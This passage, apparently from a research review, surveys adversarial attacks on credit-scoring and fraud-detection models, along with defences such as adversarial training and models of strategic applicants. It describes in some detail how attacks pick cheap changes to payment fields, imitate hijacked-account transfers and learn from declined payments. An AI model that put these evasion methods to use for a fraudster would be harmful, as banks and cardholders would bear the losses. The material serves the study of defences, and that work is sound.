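Accuracy is even less informative for fraud than for the German Credit loans, because a model that approved every payment in the European card data would be 99.83% accurate. Accuracy can also hide a successful attack. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on the same data. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%, while its accuracy stayed at 0.99.

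Zeng and colleagues instead use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. A lower cutoff catches more frauds but also flags more honest customers, so recall rises and precision usually falls. The curve plots precision against recall at every cutoff. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and about equal to the share of bad cases for a model that ranks cases at random. That share is 0.0017 for the European cards and 0.20 for Lending Club, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 would be far above chance on the card data but only modestly above it on the loans.

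### Four versions of one attack

The main experiment in *FraudBench* uses a small neural network, not a tree ensemble. The attack, called CAPGD, follows the slope of the model's error for ten steps and can move each processed input by at most 0.1. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the same trained models under four sets of conditions:

- In the unconstrained attack, every input can move independently.
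- With filtering afterwards, the software runs the same attack and then rejects any altered record that breaks a rule.
- With repair during the attack, the software corrects certain broken rules after each step, and the attack continues from the corrected record.
- With repair and a mutability mask, the attack also leaves alone any field that the manipulator could not change, such as a credit-bureau record.

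The most important rule on Lending Club is the repayment formula. For a loan of amount A at monthly interest rate r over t months,

instalment = A × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is impossible, because the instalment should now be $348.75. Filtering discards this record, while repair corrects the instalment and continues the attack.

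The table counts feasible flips, meaning altered records that change the network's decision and obey every rule. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Data | Unconstrained, then filtered | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

With repair and the mask, the attack flipped the Lending Club model's prediction for about one in ten of the roughly 26,800 test loans. Without them, it rarely produced valid loans, so an evaluator who only filtered the results would wrongly conclude that almost nobody could manipulate the model.

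The mask increased the number of feasible flips on Lending Club, even though it takes options away from the manipulator, because the repair step did not enforce some of the rules. With repair alone, 73.2% of the flips were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. With the mask there were just as many flips, and all of them were feasible. Freezing the institution's fields probably prevented errors such as more open accounts than total accounts, and the fields that borrowers control were still enough to flip the same number of decisions.

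On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. The network's PR-AUC was 0.433 on unaltered payments, 0.079 after the attack with repair, and 0.412 with the mask added. The network relied mostly on fields that a fraudster could not change. Zeng and colleagues conclude that feasibility is separate from the manipulator's capability, and that a realistic attack is dangerous when the mutable fields are also the predictive ones.

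The counts are hard to translate into real manipulation. For numerical fields, the budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. In the 396,030 Lending Club loans that Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues studied in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), the standard deviation of income was about $61,600, so a borrower could misstate income by roughly $6,200, which is plausible. But with one-hot encoding, replacing one category with another means changing two inputs by 1 each, which is ten times the budget. The attack could therefore never fully replace one loan purpose or email domain with another, although this is among the easiest changes for a person to make.

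The totals count flips in either direction, so they may include good borrowers whose altered records led to a refusal, which no applicant would want.

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences for the neural network. Adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC on Lending Club under the masked attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as a normally trained network's score on unaltered loans. Clipping extreme values before scoring did not help, which is unsurprising when the attack makes only small changes.

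### XGBoost in the same benchmark

CAPGD needs a gradient, so it cannot attack XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with Square Attack, which uses random changes, and only under the unconstrained and filtered conditions. There is therefore no tree-model result to compare with the rise from 3.7 to 2,832.3. The table gives PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, then after filtering. The last column gives results for a model that averages the outputs of XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression.

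| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| European cards | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranks last of the three under the unconstrained attack and first after filtering, while the neural network drops from first to last. On Lending Club, XGBoost ranks first under the unconstrained attack, but after filtering the three-model average beats it by only 0.007.

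The reversal probably has little to do with robustness, because the filtered scores mostly reflect performance on unaltered data, where XGBoost is usually strong. When CAPGD attacked the neural network on IEEE-CIS, no altered record passed the filter, yet the network's filtered score was 0.433, exactly its score on unaltered payments. The evaluation apparently restores the original record whenever it rejects an altered one. Under Square Attack, the network's filtered scores are also within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered data for the three datasets that have rules to enforce. The unconstrained scores do measure the effect of an attack, but only 3% of the altered records for XGBoost were feasible on IEEE-CIS, and 24% on Lending Club.

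The European card results are too noisy to support any ranking. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the card test set. XGBoost's score of 0.774 has a standard deviation of 0.223 across the three runs.

Its score on the same data under HopSkipJump was 0.002. The gap may arise because HopSkipJump normally looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, however large that change is, whereas Square Attack stays within a fixed budget. If so, the Square Attack score covers only small changes, while the HopSkipJump score covers changes of any size.

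### Success rates near 100%

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rates against tree ensembles. On a small credit-approval dataset, its black-box attack flipped the model's decision in 95.8% of cases for XGBoost, 96.1% for CatBoost (another boosting library) and 95.9% for a random forest. The attack first ranks the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It then makes increasingly large changes, concentrating on the influential features, until the decision flips. Finally, it moves the altered values back towards the originals for as long as the decision stays flipped.

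These figures provide little information about the models. The attack keeps values within valid ranges, but the experiment does not separate the fields an applicant controls from the rest, and the main results do not report how large the changes are. Without limits on the changes, an attacker can always succeed by copying an approved application. A 96% success rate under such loose limits measures how well the search works. The rate is nearly the same for every model tested, including logistic regression at 97.4%.

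The number of queries is also uncertain. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack efficient because it takes at most ten steps, but on the credit data the average was ten for every tree model, so every attack used all ten steps. Calculating SHAP values usually takes many additional queries, and often requires access to scores, which a loan applicant does not have.

Fok and colleagues tested whether an attack designed on a substitute model, a logistic regression, would also work against a random forest. The attack moved each input of a fraudulent payment by 2.2, in whichever direction lowered the regression's fraud score. Of the 36 altered payments that evaded the regression, 34 also evaded the forest, which is the 94% transfer rate the paper reports.

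In the payment shown in detail, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moved by 2.2 seconds, changes any fraudster could make. But the attack also changed all 28 anonymised mixtures, one of them from −0.15 to −2.35. Nobody outside the bank can say whether a real payment could have these values, and the experiment includes no feasibility test. Such large changes can cross thresholds in many trees at once, so it is unsurprising that the attack transferred. The experiment shows that a fraud detector without a usable slope is still vulnerable to attacks designed on another model, but not how often a fraudster could carry one out.

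### Attacks with prices

In earlier work on fraud, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) showed that standard attack software performed poorly on fraud models because it used a cutoff of 0.5. Banks usually set the cutoff much lower because fraud is so rare. If the cutoff is 0.1 and an attack lowers a payment's score from 0.7 to 0.4, the software stops and records a success, but the bank still flags the payment. Cartella and colleagues gave the software the real cutoff, froze the fields that a customer cannot edit, and penalised changes to the fields that investigators check most often. The attack then succeeded on every fraud in their main test, but on only 13.6% against a production system.

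Kireev and colleagues tested their cost-based attacks on IEEE-CIS, where a fraudster could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. These prices are based partly on darknet markets. A fraudster who evades detection gains the amount of the payment. Their search repeatedly chooses the change that improves the score most per dollar.

With a $10 budget, the fraudster can afford a new device type and email domain but not a new card. These two changes cost $0.30 together and flipped the classification of 45% of the payments the models had classified correctly. With a $30 budget, which also covers the card, the figure was 57%. Both percentages are averages over a logistic regression, a boosted tree model and a neural network called TabNet. When the fraudster attacked only if it was profitable, the average profit reached about $200 per successful attack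 against the boosted trees and TabNet.

This seems to contradict FraudBench, where the mask left only 4.3 feasible flips on the same dataset. The most likely reason is that FraudBench's budget did not allow changes of category, and all three priced fields are categories. Kireev and colleagues also used different models, with simpler inputs and an average undefended accuracy of only about 76%, where guessing would score 50%. Even so, the comparison suggests that a small numerical budget can seriously understate what a fraudster could do with a new email address.

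The Home Credit experiment is more ambitious and less believable. It treats 28 of 33 fields as changeable, with prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for a forged diploma. Raising income by $1 costs $1. The most interesting price is for an external credit score. Some people pay to share a stranger's good credit record, a practice called piggybacking, and Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal closes half the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ therefore takes

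n = log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

deals, at $10,000 each. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. This describes rising costs better than a fixed price per point does.

The average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000 per application, but this counts the entire loan as a gain. That assumption fits a fraudster who never intends to repay, not an ordinary applicant who exaggerates. Kireev and colleagues present some of the prices as examples rather than estimates.

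The study also tested models that ignore every changeable field. Accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.685 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.680 to 0.556 on Home Credit, where 0.50 is chance. A payment firm might accept the first loss, but the second would leave a lender with a model barely better than chance. Training against profit-seeking manipulation instead reduced the manipulator's success on both datasets, but this method requires a differentiable model, so it does not work on tree ensembles.

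### Lending Club studies without trees

Two further studies of Lending Club loans tested no tree ensembles. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five types of neural network on a version of the data with 28 fields and nine rules that the attack had to obey. Accuracy on unaltered records was between 66% and 70%. Under attack, it fell below 8% for four of the networks but only to 54% for the fifth. Adversarial training raised the accuracy under attack of one of the four from about 8% to 70%. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, for networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that break the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that obey them.

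Niewzwaag and colleagues found much milder effects. They attacked a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, changing only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The attacks did more damage at the cutoff the models used. The strongest attack reduced the share of defaulters the transformer caught from 76% to 51%. The starting AUC of 0.90 is unusually high for loan defaults, and one of the inputs may partly reveal the outcome.

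After adversarial training in this study, the transformer's ROC AUC was unexpectedly higher on attacked loans (0.98) than on unaltered ones (0.90). The attack moved each mutable numerical field by a fixed amount, and the model probably learned to recognise that shift. Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation. A real applicant who made a different change would not leave this trace. Consistent with this, models trained on slope-based attacks did no better than ordinary ones when the test instead pushed fields to their highest or lowest values.

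The choice of mutable fields is debatable. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant change card balance and utilisation, while FraudBench freezes bureau records but lets the borrower change the loan amount. The 2026 training study lets income and the debt ratio change independently, although a higher income should lower the ratio. A lender would have to settle these questions based on its own procedures, starting with which fields its staff verify.

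### Why trees appear both more and less robust

One reason is that researchers use searches of different strength. On the credit-approval data, Kazoom and colleagues cite a 2021 black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha that flipped a decision tree's decision only 32% of the time, compared with 86% for a linear support vector machine, which made the tree look like the safest model in the test. Four years later, Kazoom and colleagues' own attack succeeded against a decision tree in 95.7% of cases on the same dataset, so the tree's apparent advantage probably came from a weak search. Comparisons can also make trees look too vulnerable, as the 2016 digit test may have done by searching them more thoroughly than the neural network.

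XGBoost's apparent advantage in robustness over the neural network also depends on the measure. On Lending Club, the unconstrained Square Attack flipped 290 of XGBoost's decisions and 2,797 of the network's, about ten times as many. The difference in PR-AUC was much smaller, with XGBoost losing half of its filtered score and the network losing 60%. The network's training gave extra weight to defaults, which may have placed many more borrowers close to its cutoff, where a small change is enough to flip a decision.

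The models' ranking depends on the dataset, even when the search and the measure are held fixed. XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC under unconstrained attack on Lending Club and Sparkov, and the lowest on IEEE-CIS. These experiments don't support a general claim that trees are more or less robust than neural networks.

These experiments show that boosted models can fail badly under small numerical changes when those changes don't have to obey the rules of the data, and that cheap changes of category can help a fraudster in at least one payment dataset. They don't measure how many refused borrowers could get a loan from a boosted model by changing only the fields they control. That would require an exact solver, a realistic list of the fields borrowers can change, and a cost for each change. None of these experiments combines all three for a credit model.

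Gerlach and colleagues used the exact MILP on German Credit and IEEE-CIS, but with the same limit on how far each input could move. Kireev and colleagues compared their greedy search on IEEE-CIS with an exhaustive search that always finds the cheapest way to flip the model's decision. The greedy search usually found a flip at the same price, but its flips cost 1.8 times as much on average and over 100 times as much in a few cases. This test covered only three fields of a payment, and the Home Credit results come from the greedy search alone.

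The missing experiment should be practical, because holding the immutable fields constant makes the problem much smaller. With three mutable fields and 50 thresholds on each, a refused applicant can reach only 51³ = 132,651 cells, and a computer can check them all. With five such fields, there are about 345 million, and a solver could discard most of them without checking each one.

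## Experiments on banks' and payment processors' own data

A few research groups have tested manipulation on unpublished records from banks and payment processors. Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, used card payments from a processing network. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, gave university researchers access to its overdraft model, and a group at the Politecnico di Milano used transfers from an Italian bank. Such tests are rare. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored card fraud despite its economic importance.

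The attacker in all these tests is a computer program. Because the customers' records are real, the tests can show whether any change that obeys the rules of the data is effective, and how many extra false alarms a defence would cause. They can't show how often anyone attempts such a change, since no applicant or fraudster took part. They also mostly leave out the checks around a model, such as a phone call to the cardholder.

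### One payment changes many features

In most public loan tables, each column is a value that someone entered or looked up. A payment system adds engineered features, such as totals, averages and ratios over the last hour, day or month, computed from the raw records of the current payment and earlier ones. The fraudster can change only the raw record of the current payment.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a 2023 Feedzai study by Melo, Romano and colleagues, gives the example of a card with 1,200 in payments over the last hour, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster cuts this payment to 50, the hourly total falls to 1,150. If it is the fourth payment of the hour, the average falls from 300 to 287.50 and the payment's share of the total from 8.3% to 4.3%, while the count stays at four. If the fraudster instead keeps the payment at 100 but waits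 until the other three are more than an hour old, the count drops to one and the total and average both become 100.

An attack that edits the engineered features directly ignores these links. It might lower the hourly total to 1,150 but leave the payment at 100, which would mean altering a payment that has already gone through. The mutability masks in *FraudBench* don't solve this problem, because a fraudster can change the hourly total only together with other features. Robust splitting has a similar weakness if it lets every engineered feature move separately.

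Editing a model's input features directly may not work well, even for an insider who could inject the edited records. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) used a neural network's gradients to alter the engineered features of fraudulent bank transfers. The altered records fooled the network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of them also fooled a random forest trained on the same data, and the changes had to be large.

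### Feedzai's card payments

Feedzai's sample included every card with a fraudulent payment and 5% of the other cards, about 180 million payments. Melo and colleagues computed about 250 features that experts had designed for a production system. They then kept only the payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases, which left about 34 million. Fraud made up 1.2% of these, but the sampling inflates that share. The model was a boosted ensemble built with LightGBM. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of legitimate payments, it caught 58% of the frauds.

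The researchers interviewed fraud experts and gave each kind of change a cost, on a scale where making every change to its maximum would cost 100 in total.

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% of the original to five times as much | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
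| Entirely different card | 49 |

After each change, the software updated the engineered features. It could calculate them exactly when the amount changed, as in the example above. Moving a payment in time changes which other payments fall inside each window, and recalculating the features for millions of payments would be too slow, so the software estimated them, using hourly averages for busy merchants and a trained model for individual cards. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that it estimated badly, which barely affected the detector's performance. Some of the successful attacks may still depend on estimation errors, in which case they would fail in the real system.

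They compared three kinds of search:

- **Random search** tries 500 random combinations of changes and succeeds if any of them gets the fraud past the model.
- **Coordinate search** goes through the fields in random order and keeps the best value it finds for each.
- **Greedy search** tries every field at every step and makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most.

Random search succeeded on between about 20% and 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. Greedy search did better at nearly every budget, while coordinate search beat random search only at the largest budget. Changing the card was especially effective because the new card's recent history starts from zero. Real fraudsters do this too. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment histories, describes one history in which each rejection leads to an attempt with a new card. But each change uses up another stolen card, so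 this part of the result depends more on the fraudster's supply of cards than on fooling the model.

The success rates are probably higher than a fraudster could achieve. Coordinate and greedy search use the model's score after every trial, while a fraudster learns only whether a payment goes through. Random search uses only the decision, but it makes hundreds of trials per fraud without consequence. A fraudster would have to attempt a real payment for each trial, and any attempt may get the card blocked.

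Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative, and a budget of 30 doesn't correspond to a sum of money. Under their formula, halving any payment uses about 5 points of that budget, although the fraudster gives up $1,000 on a $2,000 purchase and only $10 on a $20 one.

For adversarial training, the researchers altered 5% of the frauds in the training data, added more trees to the model, and repeated this until performance under attack stopped improving. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, because a processor can't accept flagging many more good customers than that. Moderate attacks reduced the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the strongest attacks left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage.

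The retrained models did 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments, with the largest loss after training against the strongest attacks. The ordinary model scored 0.42 on this measure, so the retrained models would score about 0.39 or 0.40. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often fraudsters adapt in these ways, which the experiment did not measure. A model trained with a budget of 30, too small to cover a change of card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets.

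### A bank's overdraft model

The BGL BNP Paribas model decides whether a customer's payment may overdraw the account. It approves requests that look safe and sends the rest to staff, who can overrule it. The model is a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep, and its accuracy on test data was 80%. It had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months.

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) treated 16 of the model's 46 features as changeable. The bank does not let them name the features, but the rules that records must satisfy resemble the requirement that a customer's debt ratio equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The researchers first tried three existing attacks, which flipped between 17% and 80% of the model's correct decisions. However, every altered record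 broke at least one rule, so none of the flips was feasible.

Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 40 altered copies of a refused request and rates each one on four criteria:

- the probability that the model still refuses it
- its distance from the original request
- the size of the overdraft
- how badly it breaks the rules, which has by far the largest weight

In each of 10,000 rounds, the program keeps the better copies, then mixes and randomly alters them to produce new ones. Copies may break rules during the search, so it can pass through impossible records to reach feasible ones.

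CoEvA2 found a feasible version that the bank's model approved for 17.2% of 4,000 requests the model had rightly refused. For 8.45% of the 4,000, the approved version also had an overdraft above 1,000 currency units, the smallest amount the researchers considered relevant. These success rates are low for a search that could score up to 400,000 versions of each request with access to the model's probabilities. No customer could submit nearly that many requests, and the whole run took about 24 days.

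CoEvA2 may have missed feasible flips in the other requests. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's exact search on a public dataset of home-equity credit lines with half as many features. The search found no feasible flip in 20 hours. Exact search may therefore be too slow for credit models with many linked fields, although holding the immutable features fixed from the start might make it much faster.

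When CoEvA2 succeeded, it soon pushed the overdraft up to the largest amount the system allowed. A bank could therefore limit its losses without changing the model by having staff review every large overdraft.

The researchers also retrained the forest on 4,000 of the altered requests, labelled as ones to refuse. The same search then found no feasible flips in 4,000 new cases. They tested only this kind of attack, so a different search might still find some. Ghamizi and colleagues also don't report how many good customers the retrained model turned away. They suggest a cautious approach of running the retrained model alongside the original and treating a request that only the original approves as a probable manipulation.

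### Transfers from hijacked accounts

The Milan group studied a fraudster who has taken over a customer's online bank account through malware or phishing. Unlike someone with only a stolen card number, this fraudster can read the customer's past transfers and imitate them. Carminati, Polino and colleagues had already confirmed that such imitation was feasible in a test on data from a large Italian bank, reported in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018).

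For the 2020 study, the bank supplied about a million genuine transfers, from which it had removed all frauds. The researchers added synthetic frauds based on common schemes, so the customers in this experiment are real but the fraud is not. They trained six detectors:

- a random forest
- XGBoost
- a neural network
- a logistic regression
- a system that combines a random forest with an anomaly detector
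- Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time

Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers.

The simulated fraudster can freely choose only the amount and time of a transfer. The money must go to an account that the fraudster controls and the customer has never paid before. The simulated fraudster trains a random forest on older data from the same bank, recomputes the engineered features for each possible transfer, and sends only the transfers that this forest classifies as legitimate.

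The table gives results for a fraudster who knows nothing about the detector. In the last two columns, the first figure is for a plan of 20 transfers of €2,500 per customer and the second for five transfers of €15,000.

| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds caught | Evasive transfers missed | Victims with at least one transfer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% / 62% | 93% / 68% |
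| XGBoost | 94% | 80% / 87% | 69% / 26% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% / 88% | 44% / 22% |
| Forest with anomaly detector | 90% | 54% / 84% | 100% / 36% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100% / 98% | 0% / 5% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 95% / 75% | 6% / 26% |

The random forest missed about 4% of ordinary frauds but more than 60% of evasive ones. The bank would still have noticed most of the attacks, because a single flagged transfer is enough to expose the fraudster. If each of ten transfers had an independent 63% chance of escaping detection, all ten would escape only 1% of the time. Banksealer's results are weak evidence about evasion because it missed 88% of even the ordinary frauds. The researchers had kept the bank's settings, which gave high risk mainly to foreign transactions.

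Partial knowledge of the detector hardly helped the fraudster. With 20 planned transfers, the random forest missed 63% of the evasive ones when the fraudster knew neither its training data nor its features, 57% when the fraudster had the training data, and 65% when the fraudster knew the features.

In this experiment, a fraudster with an exact copy of the detector is never caught, because the program can test every transfer in advance. The share of planned transfers it could send is therefore more informative than the share caught. With 20 planned transfers of €2,500, it could send 39% against the random forest, 59% against XGBoost and 99.5% against logistic regression. So even with complete knowledge of the detector, the fraudster could not send every planned transfer, at least at these fixed amounts.

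*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) followed up on the study by Carminati and colleagues and tested a countermeasure, which the earlier study had not done. The simulated fraudster continued for two months while the bank retrained its detector every week or two. Frauds that the detector missed entered the training data as legitimate transfers, so the attack combined evasion with poisoning. The data were again mostly genuine transfers with synthetic frauds, plus a small set that contained real frauds.

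A fraudster with no knowledge of the detector stole between €42,000 and €65,000 from 30 customers when the bank used a random forest, and between €147,000 and €265,000 when it used XGBoost. The thefts grew from week to week. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to poisoning, but Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that even many fraudsters together could influence a model trained on so many transactions. The thefts may instead have grown because each successful one became part of the customer's own history, which made the next large transfer look less unusual. Whether the bank retrained weekly or every two weeks made little difference, which fits this explanation somewhat better than poisoning.

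The defence in this study relies on details of a transfer that the fraudster cannot imitate. The software takes genuine transfers and keeps their amounts and times, but replaces the recipient and the connection details, as if someone else had sent the money. It labels these altered transfers as fraud and retrains the detector on the ones that the current version misses.

With this defence, the random forest detected the attack on at least 95.6% of victims, and XGBoost stopped it almost completely when the fraudster did not have an exact copy. The defence reduced losses for most detectors by 18% to 84% even when the fraudster knew everything, including the defence. The exception was the forest with the anomaly detector, which improved less and sometimes got worse.

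False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. Even before this increase, the detectors flagged far more legitimate transfers than those in the 2020 study, with XGBoost flagging about 5%. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 good transfers would then flag between about 5,700 and 9,100. Few banks could investigate that many, and a stricter limit on alerts would probably make the reduction in theft smaller.

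### Attackers that learn from declined payments

Most card fraudsters have neither the customer's history nor a bank's old data. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulate a fraudster who learns only from whether each payment goes through. They tested the attack on non-proprietary data: simulated card payments, the public European card data and artificial clusters of points, with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate cases.

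The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program draws the details of a payment, such as the amount, from a probability distribution. The reward is 1 if the payment is accepted and 0 if it is declined, and the program shifts the distribution towards the details of accepted payments. Every trial is also an attempted theft, so the program must balance trying new details against repeating successful ones. Black-box searches such as HopSkipJump do not address this trade-off, since they are meant for settings where queries before the real attack carry no penalty.

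The simulated payments are the most useful of the three datasets because their features have known meanings. The table shows the average share of payments accepted over the first 300 attempts and over all 4,000.

| What the fraudster controls | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 15% / 75% | 72% / 89% |
| Only the payment's own details, not the card's or terminal's history | 24% / 28% | 79% / 97% |

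The second row is closer to real card fraud. In that test, the neural network failed almost completely, while the random forest accepted an average of only 28% of the learning program's payments, even after thousands of attempts. The forest already missed 18% of the ordinary simulated frauds, so the program achieved little against it. The program did much better against the forest on the European card data, where an average of 69% of its payments were accepted when it controlled a quarter of the features and knew the values of another half in advance. However, the researchers had to choose those features at random because the data are anonymised. They did not test a boosted model.

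The detector stays the same throughout the 4,000 attempts, which favours the fraudster. The number of cards needed is a more serious obstacle, because at an average acceptance rate of 28%, about 2,900 payments fail, and a failed payment can get the card blocked.

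## Models of applicants who respond to the scoring rule

Most of the search programs described so far make any change within their budget that flips the decision. A real applicant may decide that the change isn't worth the trouble. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model that choice as a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule, and each applicant then picks the record x′ that maximises

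benefit of the decision at x′ − cost of moving from x to x′.

The lender knows the costs and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. An approved applicant changes nothing. A refused applicant finds the approved record that costs least to reach, and changes to it only if that cost is below the benefit of approval. In the small loan model, the MILP gave a cost of 9 for the applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62. This applicant changes their data if they value approval at 10, for a net gain of 1, but not if they value it at 8.

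The calculation is the same as for worst-case evasion, with the value of approval as the budget, but some of the applicants who respond would repay. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that responses harm the decision-maker only when the right answer is "no". A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower gains a customer if that borrower then gets past the cutoff.

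A model can lose much of its accuracy if it is trained without anticipating how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment on spam data in which such a model was 81% accurate on unaltered records but about 54% accurate once simulated users responded, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Clusters just past the thresholds

Suppose every applicant values approval at 10, and each extra thousand of income costs them 3 and each point of utilisation removed costs them 1. Among those earning 40 or more, everyone with a utilisation between 60 and 68 lowers it to 59. At 69 the cost equals the benefit, and Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent person does nothing. In this group, the lender would see a cluster at exactly 59 and nobody from 60 to 68. Among applicants whose utilisation is already low enough, there would be a similar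 cluster at an income of 40 and nobody at 37, 38 or 39.

Tree C has a threshold at 39, but no crowd forms there because crossing it doesn't lead to approval. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, the threshold an applicant needs to cross for approval depends on their other features, so crowds would probably form at many values and be harder to spot than a crowd at a single credit-score cutoff.

Moving the cutoff changes these incentives abruptly. At any cutoff from −0.1 up to just below +0.7, the lender approves the same people and they respond in the same way, but at +0.7 or above it refuses everyone. At −0.5, the applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 needs to change only utilisation, which costs 3, so they respond even if they value approval at 8.

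A linear rule is much easier to correct for applicants' responses. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, explain that if the effort of changing features is measured by straight-line distance, everyone who responds to a linear rule moves in the same direction. The lender can raise the cutoff by the greatest distance anyone would move, and its decisions are then the same as if nobody had responded.

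With trees, the lender has to move the split thresholds. Suppose it wants to approve exactly those applicants whose true income is at least 40 and whose true utilisation is at most 59. An applicant can add at most 3 thousand of income or remove at most 9 points of utilisation, so the lender moves Tree A's threshold to 43 and Tree B's to 51. This keeps out everyone it wanted to refuse. But it also keeps out some applicants it wanted to approve. For example, an applicant with a true income of 41 and a true utilisation of 56 must now change both, at a cost of 12, and gives up.

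No other model would solve this problem, because any approved record that this applicant could reach is also within reach of someone the lender wants to refuse. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove a more general result for costs based on straight-line distance. Once people respond to the rule, the approval region cannot have sharp outward corners, however flexible the model. Tree ensembles normally produce regions with such corners when applicants do not respond.

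### When the lender retrains

If applicants overstate their income, those who report 40 include some who earn 37. More of the loans to applicants who report 40 then default, so a retrained tree has a higher threshold, and applicants overstate their income by more.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, studied this process for a cutoff on a single feature. If everyone responds perfectly, there is a stable cutoff, one that retraining on the resulting data leaves unchanged. No cutoff is stable if some people never respond. They are the only people left just below the current cutoff, and many of them are good risks, so retraining lowers the cutoff to admit them. Others then respond to the lower cutoff, and retraining raises it again. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the cutoff swung substantially even when almost everyone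 responded.

### Misstatement and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every response as gaming, meaning that it changes the record but not the true outcome. In their example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, so parents buy books that go unread. In lending, the same change in an input can be a real improvement or gaming. An applicant can cut utilisation from 62% to 59% by repaying debt or by moving some spending to a card the lender doesn't see.

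Suppose the lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 100 on a default, and the applicant has an 85% chance of repaying. The model receives a utilisation of 59 whether the applicant pays down the card or only moves the spending. If paying down the card raises the chance of repayment to 93%, the lender expects to gain 0.93 × 10 − 0.07 × 100 = 2.3 from approving the loan. If the applicant only moves the spending, the chance stays at 85% and the lender expects to lose 6.5.

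Data on past loans isn't enough to determine which changes make an applicant more likely to repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that people who change their features to resemble those of people with better past outcomes also improve their own outcomes. This is plausible for someone who repays debt, but borrowers who always kept their utilisation low may also have been careful in other ways, and someone who has only recently lowered theirs may not be.

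Applicants also choose between manipulation and improvement. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold prefer manipulation, which is easier but may fail, to improvement, which is harder but certain to work. If improvement is hard enough, everyone who responds manipulates. A lender that checks payslips makes it harder to claim a false income without making it harder to get a real pay rise.

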